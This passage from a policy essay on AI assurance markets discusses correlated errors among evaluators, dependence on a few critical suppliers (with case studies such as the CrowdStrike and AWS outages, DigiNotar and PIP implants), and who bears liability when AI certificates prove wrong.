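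The number of firms in a market can be a poor guide to how much independent scrutiny they provide. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, ten firms whose misses have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent assessors, while two firms with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 1.8. If the firms in each market are of equal size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000 for the ten and 5,000 for the two. A competition authority would therefore be more worried about the two-firm market, even though it provides more independent scrutiny.

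Kim and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 employers chose an AI model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error, but 20 employers using various models did not provide 20 independent chances. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers or model families may overstate the diversity of a system that combines several models.

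The number of firms still matters for other reasons. Two assurers with the same benchmark may interview different staff, interpret an ambiguous result differently or disagree about whether to publish it. A single firm could use five very different methods, but fear of losing the client could affect how it reports the results of all five. Having several firms protects mainly against a common incentive, rather than the common errors that using several methods mainly guards against.

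Diversity of method can be measured directly by giving assurers a system with planted flaws. Suppose two assurers look for 50 planted flaws and each misses ten. If their misses are independent, about two flaws should escape both, but at a correlation of 0.5 about six should. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers. But people can plant only flaws they have already thought of, so two assurers might do well on familiar flaws and still share a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

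Changing the models that assurers use might also help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes ways to train models that are individually accurate but less likely to be wrong together.

### When a common method is better

A shared method keeps results comparable across assurers. It also lets assurers learn from one another's mistakes, because when one finds a faulty test, all the others can correct it.

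Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than many scholars think. Part of their case applies only to fields like hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. The number of unsafe AI models that can pass an assessment has no such limit.

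Two of their other arguments do carry over to assurance. They point out that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. They also show that a single system combining many different algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms do separately, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. A large assurer could try this by running many methods on each model, but the methods would have to be really different. When Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the nine judges' votes, they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors.

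A common method is worth having if it is accurate enough and the harm from all systems failing together isn't too great. In the example of the ten flawed systems, suppose that pooled experience reduces the common method's chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 10%, while ten separate methods each still miss it 20% of the time. If each missed flaw counts as one unit of harm, and *L* is the additional harm if all ten systems fail together, the expected harm is 1 + 0.1 × *L* with the common method and almost exactly 2 with separate ones. The common method is better as long as *L* is less than 10, which means that ten simultaneous failures must be less than twice as bad as ten separate ones.

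Recruitment software and customer-service chatbots often meet this condition. Most of their failures are limited in scale, and complaints and statistics reveal many of them soon enough for assurers to improve the test. Catastrophic risks from frontier models are much less likely to meet it. A failure that affected every leading model could be far more than twice as bad as the same number of isolated failures, and assurers may have no errors to learn from before a catastrophe occurs.

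A test that assurers share can also become less reliable with use. Once developers know the test, they can train their models to pass it without making them safer, so every assurer who uses it becomes more likely to miss a problem. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the test's faults, and letting them do so was one of the main reasons for sharing it.

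## Operational dependence on a few suppliers

Operational dependence is exposure to harm when a supplier stops work, suffers a breach, raises its price or has to leave the market, even if its judgements were sound. For example, the clients of a firm that owns a secret test have a problem if the firm goes bankrupt, suffers a break-in or doubles its price.

Four things determine how bad the harm is. Substitutability is whether another supplier could do the same work to an acceptable standard. Switching cost is the money and time a client needs to move to that supplier. Shared failure occurs when one fault stops the service for many clients at once. Inability to punish means a regulator can't remove a supplier without hurting the people the regulator is trying to protect.

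A customer can depend on one supplier even in a market with many. Many vendors sell compliance software, for example, but a company that has kept its audit evidence in one vendor's system for years may find it expensive to leave. If moving would cost the company $90,000 once, and it expects to need the software for three more years, its current vendor can charge up to $30,000 a year more than a rival before switching saves money.

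### Shared failure in security software and cloud computing

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update was one of the small files that CrowdStrike sends out between software releases, which describe new kinds of attack to look for.

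According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature introduced that February defined 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first few files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, and computers that received it crashed when they tried to read the missing input. The program that checked files before release had approved this one because it was also written for 21 inputs. Releasing such files in stages would have limited the damage to the first group of customers, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

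CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they belonged to important organisations. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, an insurance analysis, put the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gave an average loss of $43.6 million per affected company, implying that about 124 were affected. They included every airline on the list and about three quarters of the top banks and healthcare organisations. Insurance covered only 10–20%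 of the loss.

CrowdStrike had about 15% of its market in 2023, which adds only 225 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so a competition authority could have considered the market healthy. Customers also had many alternatives, but these did not help them during the July 2024 outage. An assurer with a modest share of the market could be just as disruptive if its clients included most hospitals.

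CrowdStrike puts each release of its software through a Microsoft certification programme, and the tests use the latest files available at the time. Those tests could not have caught a fault in a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. A certificate for an AI system has the same weakness if the developer can change the system's instructions or safeguards without a new assessment.

The cloud outage of October 2025 began with a fault in Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. The fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of a program update the directory entry that tells computers where to find DynamoDB. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan for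 the entry with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that plan while it was in use, leaving the entry empty. AWS ran several copies so that the system would survive if one failed, but this fault arose because two working copies interfered with each other.

Engineers restored the entry in under three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it broke down while trying to reconnect to them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the early afternoon, although servers already running stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, with some delay, but some customers couldn't sign in to AWS even from other regions. For nearly three hours, customers also couldn't open a support case.

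SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, among other services. An assurer that used ChatGPT to grade test results would have had to stop work because of a fault at AWS, a company it may never have dealt with.

### How financial supervisors identify critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities use these registers to work out how many important institutions would suffer if a supplier failed, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025, a month after the AWS outage, the authorities designated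 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and Accenture.

One of the authorities then acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier obstructs it, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue, for at most six months. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the supplier. This threat isn't very credible, because a bank that runs most of its systems on one cloud could suffer more damage from obeying the order than from the risk that prompted it.

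The UK Treasury designates critical third parties after consulting the financial regulators, whose rules for these suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules require designated suppliers to test their resilience regularly and report incidents. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

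Both regimes exist to protect the financial system, so neither would cover an evaluator whose only clients are AI developers. Accenture is on the EU list because of its technology work for financial firms, not its evaluations for Anthropic. But the EU's method would suit AI assurance, because it starts from who relies on a supplier and for what, which market share doesn't show.

### DigiNotar

In 2011 browsers had to stop trusting the assurer DigiNotar almost overnight. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues certificates confirming that a website belongs to the organisation it names. Browsers accept these certificates automatically, so anyone who can issue a false one can impersonate a website without the visitor noticing.

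An intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems in June 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian Gmail user reported a browser warning, which exposed the false Google certificate. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, had encountered it. Someone had probably been able to read these users' email.

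Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved within days to make their browsers reject DigiNotar's certificates. This protected people in Iran but caused problems for the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for many of its websites and for connections between its computer systems. At first Mozilla made an exception for the government's certificates, because the Dutch authorities believed they were safe. On 3 September the government announced that it no longer trusted them either. It took over DigiNotar's operations while agencies replaced their certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give them more time. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

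Several other companies could issue the same kind of certificate, but switching still took weeks because each agency had to find every system that used a DigiNotar certificate, then obtain and install a replacement. During those weeks, the government had to choose between relying on certificates that might be false and rejecting them, which might stop services.

Withdrawing an AI certificate would be less abrupt, since no browser checks it and a hospital's diagnostic software would keep running. But people might keep relying on the certificate because nobody tells them it was withdrawn.

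### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

A US grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002 for destroying documents about its client Enron, and a jury convicted the firm in June. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron's account, and more than 2,000 public companies had to find another auditor. Almost all of the largest moved to the four remaining big firms. In 2005, after Andersen's audit business had already collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's jury instructions were wrong.

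Three months after that ruling, KPMG, one of the four surviving firms, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes through fraudulent shelters. It paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the criminal charge if the firm kept to the terms. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent employees and even affect the national economy.

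The small number of large audit firms may not be why KPMG escaped a trial. Prosecutors were making similar agreements with companies in less concentrated industries, and the $456 million penalty was heavy. But closing a firm does more harm when fewer remain, because clients have fewer auditors without conflicts to choose from. Demarigny notes that some European companies that need a new auditor already have so little choice that they risk becoming "audit orphans".

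Demarigny also describes a "butterfly effect", in which a scandal in one kind of audit spreads to another. If a dominant accounting firm collapsed because of its financial audits, online platforms would also lose it as the auditor of their algorithms, even if its algorithm audits had been excellent. An AI regulator could not prevent this, because financial audits are outside its remit. The risk applies to any large accounting or consulting firm that takes up frontier AI audits, but not to a specialist such as METR.

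When a regulator is reluctant to remove a large assurer, the assurer also has less reason to be honest and careful, because it expects a fine and a monitor rather than the loss of its clients.

### Compliance platforms and registers

Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, faced allegations of fraud in the spring of 2026. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an anonymous former client called DeepDelver accused the company of producing fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms. DeepDelver also published leaked reports and a leaked spreadsheet. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, a piece of investor research, puts the alleged number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

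Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test each customer's controls and issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that reports look alike because they follow common standards. The company said it had more than 1,700 customers. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a smear campaign by an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen internal data. He also apologised to customers and admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering every active customer a free re-audit.

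An anonymous post is weak evidence of fraud, and Delve's changes suggest that something was wrong with its audits but are not an admission of fraud. Who is right matters less for operational dependence. If DeepDelver is right, hundreds of companies had reports they couldn't use. If Kaushik is right, one intruder with an ordinary customer account took confidential material about many companies at once, and Delve had to notify those it knew were affected. Either way, customers whose own controls were sound had to spend time on a second audit or explain to buyers why they didn't need one.

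Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that some clients were moving to rival platforms, and Sacra expects established vendors such as Vanta to benefit. It is reasonable for buyers who want a safe choice to move to these vendors, but doing so concentrates the market further, and the next failure could affect many more than 1,700 customers.

American accountants are worried about the same weakness across the industry. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that some audit firms rely too much on outside platforms, which can lead to identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for very different clients. The article does not mention Delve. The AICPA has told the accountants who inspect other firms' work that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. When they see warning signs, they may compare about five from different partners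 at the same firm. This can expose copied work within one firm, but a platform may supply the same template to many firms, and an inspector checking one firm at a time could miss that.

These problems could spread to AI certificates. The joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC is expected to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If buyers receive it together with a SOC 2 report, doubts about the platform behind one could reduce trust in the other.

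Registers are a smaller risk. From 2029, an auditor will need to be on California's register to sell covered AI audits there and, according to CalMatters, must display its registration number in all its advertising. An auditor that the agency removed by mistake would lose that business immediately and have no other register to use. But a register is mostly a list, so the state can keep copies and correct an error quickly if someone is responsible for doing so. A compliance platform is much harder to replace because it holds years of evidence in its own format and has live connections to its customers' systems.

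### Evaluators that depend on developers

METR's embedded work covers Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who broke into METR might learn about both companies. An evaluator becomes a more attractive target for thieves, including those who work for a government, as it works with more developers.

Developers can reduce this danger by keeping their secrets on their own equipment. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's machines, so METR presumably holds fewer sensitive files itself. But this makes METR more dependent on Anthropic, which could end an evaluation by disabling six accounts. It also makes later checks harder, because a second evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. An evaluator that keeps its own copies can defend its conclusions if they are disputed, but it has more to lose in a break-in.

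Replacing an evaluator would also be slow, because a new team needs months to learn how a developer works. If METR lost its funding or had a serious breach, Anthropic and OpenAI would both need a replacement at the same time, probably from the same few candidates.

Many assurers also use the clouds and models of the companies they assess. Suppose an assurer monitors a hospital's AI system, and both the system and the monitor run on AWS. If both stop, the hospital loses a service but isn't relying on unmonitored software. In the October outage, the monitor alone could have failed, which is worse. Servers already running stayed up, but customers couldn't start new ones, so the AI system might have kept working while a monitor that starts a new server for each check failed. Running the monitor on another company's cloud would avoid this particular problem, at extra cost.

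Dependence on a developer's model is harder to avoid. An assurer that uses Claude as a grader needs Anthropic to keep offering the same version at an affordable price. When Anthropic retires that version, the assurer must switch to another grader, and because graders make different mistakes, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, remove the risk of retirement but are usually less capable. Open-source testing tools offer similar protection. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, for example, but assurers can keep using their existing copies of Promptfoo's free software.

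### Suspending an assurer with 40% of certificates

Suppose 1,000 companies each need an AI certificate that lasts a year. One assurer holds 400 of these certificates, and four others hold 150 each. Renewals are spread evenly over the year, so the large assurer completes about 33 renewals a month and the other four complete 50 in total. A regulator then finds that the large assurer has been falsifying some of its tests and suspends it.

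If one of five AI assurers were suspended and it held 40% of the market, the other four would have to do two thirds more work to replace it. Suppose they could do 20% more by working longer hours, or ten extra audits a month between them. If they never grew beyond that, 280 companies would be without a certificate a year later, and the number would not fall after that. If the suspended assurer had held only 10% of the market, the others would have needed to do only 11% more work, and no company would have had to wait.

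The other firms can grow fastest by hiring the suspended assurer's staff, as the other large accounting firms did after Andersen collapsed. This example assumes they hire all of its auditors after six months, which is optimistic because some may have taken part in the falsification. The regulator must also decide whether to cancel the 400 certificates immediately or let each one run until it expires. The table shows how many companies would have no valid certificate in each case.

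| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator cancels all 400 at once | 400 | 340 | 80 | 0 |
| Certificates run until they expire | 0 | 140 | 80 | 0 |

The backlog lasts more than 14 months either way, because the same number of auditors have the same amount of work. If the other firms hire only half of the suspended firm's auditors, about 80 companies will still lack a certificate after two years.

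Cancelling the certificates at once does far more harm to companies whose systems are sound than letting the certificates expire. The companies would together spend about 3,600 months without a certificate, compared with about 1,200 if the certificates ran until they expired. But the 400 certificates have an average of six months left, so letting them run would leave customers relying for a total of 2,400 months on certificates from an assurer that the regulator no longer trusts. A regulator could reduce both harms by cancelling only the unsound certificates, but it would first have to identify them, perhaps without any staff who could repeat the tests.

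Under the EU's AI Act, when a national authority withdraws a notified body's designation, certificates that the body properly issued can remain valid for nine months on two conditions. The authorities must confirm that there is no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take responsibility for the systems and reassess them within a year. The authorities can extend the nine months by three months at a time. In the example, the other assurers would have replaced only 190 of the 400 certificates after nine months, so the authorities would need to grant extensions. Each of the 400 companies would also need another notified body to accept responsibility for its system immediately, even though that body would not yet have examined the system and would already have more work than it could do.

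## Who is liable when an assurance is wrong

People have usually acted on a certificate by the time it proves wrong, and some may have lost money or been injured. A liability gap is a loss caused by wrong assurance that no solvent party has to pay for. It can exist even when everyone agrees who made the mistake, because the party at fault may have no money or may owe the victim no legal duty.

### One loss and five possible defendants

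Suppose a start-up sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. The start-up pays an assurer $50,000 to test the software, and a hospital buys the software because of the resulting certificate. The assurer did not test it on scans from older machines, on which it often misses tumours. A hundred patients get their diagnoses too late, and their losses come to $50 million.

The developer is the obvious defendant. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and patients who sue under it don't have to prove the developer was careless. But the start-up has only $2 million and a $5 million insurance policy, and it goes bankrupt, so the patients can recover $7 million at most.

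The hospital has more money, but the patients will generally have to prove that it was careless. The hospital will reply that it chose a product that an expert had certified, and this defence works better the more trustworthy the certificate looked.

The patients have no contract with the assurer, so they must persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. The start-up did have a contract, and whoever winds up its affairs could sue for breach, but assurers usually cap what they will pay. The certifier SGS, for example, limits any claim under its general conditions of service to ten times the fee or $20,000, whichever is less. Such a cap can't bind the patients, who never agreed to it, but assurers also state in their reports that only the client may rely on the findings. That gives a court a reason to find that the assurer owed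 nobody else a duty.

The accreditor judged whether the assurer was competent but never saw the software, so the patients would struggle to show that the accreditor's mistake caused their injuries.

Finally, the regulator may be immune from lawsuits. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 killed 123 people. The airline and victims' families sued the US government for certifying an aircraft that they said did not meet federal fire rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims, ruling that the government could not be sued over its policy choice about how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work.

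Unless a court holds the hospital or the assurer liable, the patients will bear at least $43 million of the loss. They would bear much less if the developer were rich. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the victims' families could claim from Boeing, which had the money to pay them.

### Why courts limit the duty to third parties

The leading American case concerned the auditors of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer. In 1924 the auditors, Touche, Niven, certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of more than $1 million and gave the company 32 signed copies. Stern was actually insolvent, and its staff had invented about $700,000 of the money customers supposedly owed it. A finance company called Ultramares lent to Stern after seeing a copy and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt the next year.

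In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court threw out an award of about $187,000 to Ultramares, which had lent money to a company called Stern. A jury had found Stern's auditors negligent. The auditors knew that Stern would show copies of its audited balance sheet to lenders, but not which lenders or how large the loans would be. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that holding auditors liable for negligence to everyone who read their work would expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which can cover an auditor who signs without any genuine belief in the figures.

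The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that it had really lost more than £400,000. The judges asked whether the auditors could have foreseen the loss, whether they had a close enough relationship with Caparo, and whether it was fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. They held that the law requires company audits so that shareholders as a group can supervise the directors, not to help investors decide what to buy.

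A court could treat a bank the same way if the bank chose an AI vendor after reading the vendor's Illinois audit. The audit exists to show whether the vendor complies with the Act, but the bank used it to make a purchasing decision.

California's Supreme Court gave further reasons for limiting auditors' duty to third parties in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Auditors check figures that the client produced, so full liability could be out of proportion to their share of the blame. Lenders and investors can investigate a company for themselves or demand better terms. The court also doubted that more liability would make audits more accurate, and thought it might make them scarcer. It still allowed claims by the particular people an auditor intended to influence. The argument that third parties can protect themselves is much weaker for AI, because even a large bank usually can't inspect a frontier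 model, and a bystander hurt by one had no chance to negotiate.

These cases were about lost money. Courts are more willing to compensate injuries, so the patients in the example have a better chance than Ultramares did. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An appeal court let the claim go ahead even though the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes.

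Certifiers can escape liability for physical damage too. After the hull of the cargo ship *Nicholas H* cracked, a surveyor from a classification society, a body that certifies ships, let it sail with temporary repairs. It sank a week later with cargo worth about $6 million. The law limited the shipowner's liability, so the cargo's owners recovered only about $500,000 from it. They sued the society for the rest, alleging that the surveyor had been careless. In 1995 the House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care, which left them with a loss of more than $5 million. The judges worried that such claims would distract classification societies from their work for safety at sea and turn them into an extra layer of insurance.

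### The PIP breast implants

The leading test of a certifier's liability to injured people involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV first approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the implants' design and certified it in March 2004.

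The approved design used a medical silicone gel from NuSil. From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with its own cheaper gel, made from industrial silicone, and hid it when the auditors came. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In those years, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone examine the implants.

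French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported estimates that 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had the implants. PIP could not compensate them, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France, which left TÜV as the main solvent defendant. In 2020 the EU court held that a German patient could not use the EU treaties' ban on nationality discrimination to get around the insurance restriction.

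Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court said that TÜV's contract with PIP was not meant to protect patients and that extending it to them would make TÜV's liability indefinite, much as Cardozo had feared. It also thought that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

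In *Schmitt*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required of notified bodies, which certify devices. The EU court answered that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court agreed that notified bodies check devices to protect patients. However, as the law firm Bristows explains in a note on the case, the directive itself gave patients no direct claim. National law determined when a careless notified body had to pay.

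The German court then dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV had any warning signs to act on. In 2020, in another PIP case, it accepted that a notified body could owe patients damages under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract. German patients can therefore sue, but proving a breach may be hard.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held that it was and ordered it to pay 1,700 women €3,000 each while experts assessed their injuries. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Paris judges also held TÜV liable, but only from September 2006, which excluded several hundred of about 2,500 claimants, according to Le Quotidien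 du Médecin.

By then the Aix court had changed its position in a separate case. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) pointed to an obvious mismatch over several years between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. In 2004 PIP bought none of that gel and made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors had acknowledged checking the purchasing department's accounts. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) held that the mismatch was a warning sign that justified a surprise visit.

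TÜV reasonably replied that PIP bought many raw materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to isolate the orders for one gel, estimate how much the implants needed and allow for old stock. It said nobody does this without a reason for suspicion, and that until 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured at about the average rate for silicone implants. The French judges did not accept that comparing the gel orders with what the implants needed was too much to ask. But they quashed part of the Aix judgment because it held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud had begun. In a related case, the Cour de cassation rejected September 2006 as the starting date because the gel purchases had been suspicious earlier (*Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541*, 2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that further French judgments in 2024 confirmed that a certifier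 could be liable.

French and German courts applied the same EU ruling to the same certifier and the same fraud but reached different results. This was partly because French law has a general principle that anyone whose fault harms another must repair the harm, whereas under German law Schmitt needed a contract or a specific rule that protected her. French judges also had figures from a criminal investigation on PIP's gel purchases, while the German courts in Schmitt's case found no sign that should have alerted TÜV.

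The duty to be alert means that more access brings AI assurers more liability. An auditor who never sees the purchase records can't be blamed for missing a problem in them. Evaluators who work inside a developer may see thousands of internal messages and test results, and after an accident a lawyer could search these for one that should have worried the evaluators. An assurer concerned about lawsuits might therefore prefer less access.

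### How rating agencies avoided liability

American rating agencies had unusual legal protection when their mortgage ratings failed in 2008. Courts often treated a published rating as an opinion on a matter of public concern, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper editorial. An investor might then have to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply this protection to ratings that agencies had given only to a select group of investors. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator could have more protection for a report it posts online than for a confidential one it gives to a few buyers.

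The SEC's Rule 436(g) provided the other protection by exempting rating agencies from the liability that experts such as accountants face for their opinions in a registration statement, which companies must file to sell securities to the public. If such an opinion is misleading, investors can sue the expert, who then has to show reasonable grounds for believing it.

Congress removed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The leading agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements, in what Manns describes as a high-stakes game of chicken. SEC rules required ratings in the statements for asset-backed securities, so that market was about to freeze. The SEC immediately suspended its requirement, first for six months and then indefinitely. The agencies could defeat the reform because there were so few of them. If several respected competitors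 had been willing to accept liability, issuers could have hired them instead.

Congress also made it easier to bring fraud claims against an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating. Manns expects this to achieve little, because investors rarely learn enough to make such a claim and an agency can protect itself by keeping records of its checks. He suspects Congress kept the change narrow because it feared private lawsuits would quickly bankrupt the agencies.

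The Justice Department had more success than private investors did in most cases. Its 2013 suit against S&P relied on a 1989 law against frauds that affect banks. S&P, whose product is an independent opinion, argued that its statements about its independence and objectivity were "puffery", vague praise on which no reasonable investor would rely. The judge rejected this argument. The settlements with S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2017 totalled about $2.2 billion.

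Most of that money went to governments, not to the investors who had relied on the ratings. One exception was the Californian pension fund CalPERS, which sued on its own behalf and recovered $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's. Manns cites estimates of more than $1 trillion in losses and write-downs from subprime mortgages. The two government settlements come to about 0.2% of that, although the agencies were only one of several causes of the losses.

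### What an AI certificate does in court

Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a much stronger legal benefit than the law that passed. They would have let the state's Attorney General appoint private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The law firm Pillsbury described the result as a "certification shield". The table compares the bill versions GovBuddy collected with Connecticut's rule as first enacted in 2026.

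| Text | Effect of a certificate or audit when an injured person sues the developer |
|---|---|
| SB 813, first shield | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, later draft | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| SB 813, as enacted | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut, as first enacted | The developer can offer it as evidence about harms within the verifier's approved scope |

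Suppose the start-up from the first example had $100 million, enough to pay all its patients. Under the first shield, it could defeat their claims by producing its certificate, even if it had carelessly ignored the problem with older scanners. The patients could still sue the certifier, but they would face the usual obstacles for third parties. None of the versions made a certifier liable to victims. The first draft let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's appointment if a system it had certified caused significant harm, which would have punished the certifier without compensating anyone.

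The draft said that the shield would encourage investment and adherence to best practice by reducing the risk of lawsuits. A developer is also more likely to volunteer for a demanding assessment if it gets something in return. If the bill had made certifiers liable for the claims that developers escaped, it could have offered this protection without widening the liability gap, but certifiers would have needed enough money to pay those claims.

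The enacted text leaves the developer's liability in place and lets a judge or jury decide how much an audit proves. An audit could still give the developer some protection, because a respected auditor's signature may impress jurors who can't evaluate an AI system themselves. Under the text, failing to meet one of its standards also does not by itself make anyone liable.

Connecticut's rule was narrower because verification counted only in private claims over injury or property damage, so a developer couldn't use it against the Attorney General or a state agency. The rule also excluded developers who had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction it required. Legislators later rewrote the pilot scheme but kept a rule on using verification in private lawsuits. Under the original Act, the state could remove a verifier if a model it had approved caused the kind of harm verification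 was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were to blame. As in California's draft, removing the verifier would not compensate the victims.

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessments itself. The Act sets no minimum amount. Insurance reduces the risk that an assurer can't pay, but it pays out only if the assurer is legally liable. The older directive on medical devices had a similar requirement, which therefore did not settle whether PIP's victims could recover from TÜV.

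Contracts between developers and assurers can weaken liability further. An assurer may cap its client's claims or have the client promise to reimburse it if a third party sues. The SEC doesn't consider a financial auditor independent if a client has promised to cover the cost of the auditor's negligence. An AI assurer with such a promise from a developer would have less to fear from a careless report and another reason to want that developer to stay solvent.

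### A $1 million fee and a $1 billion loss

Illinois counts a property loss as a catastrophe if it reaches $1 billion, which is about two years' revenue for the smallest developer that must have an audit. An auditor's fee is likely to be tiny by comparison.

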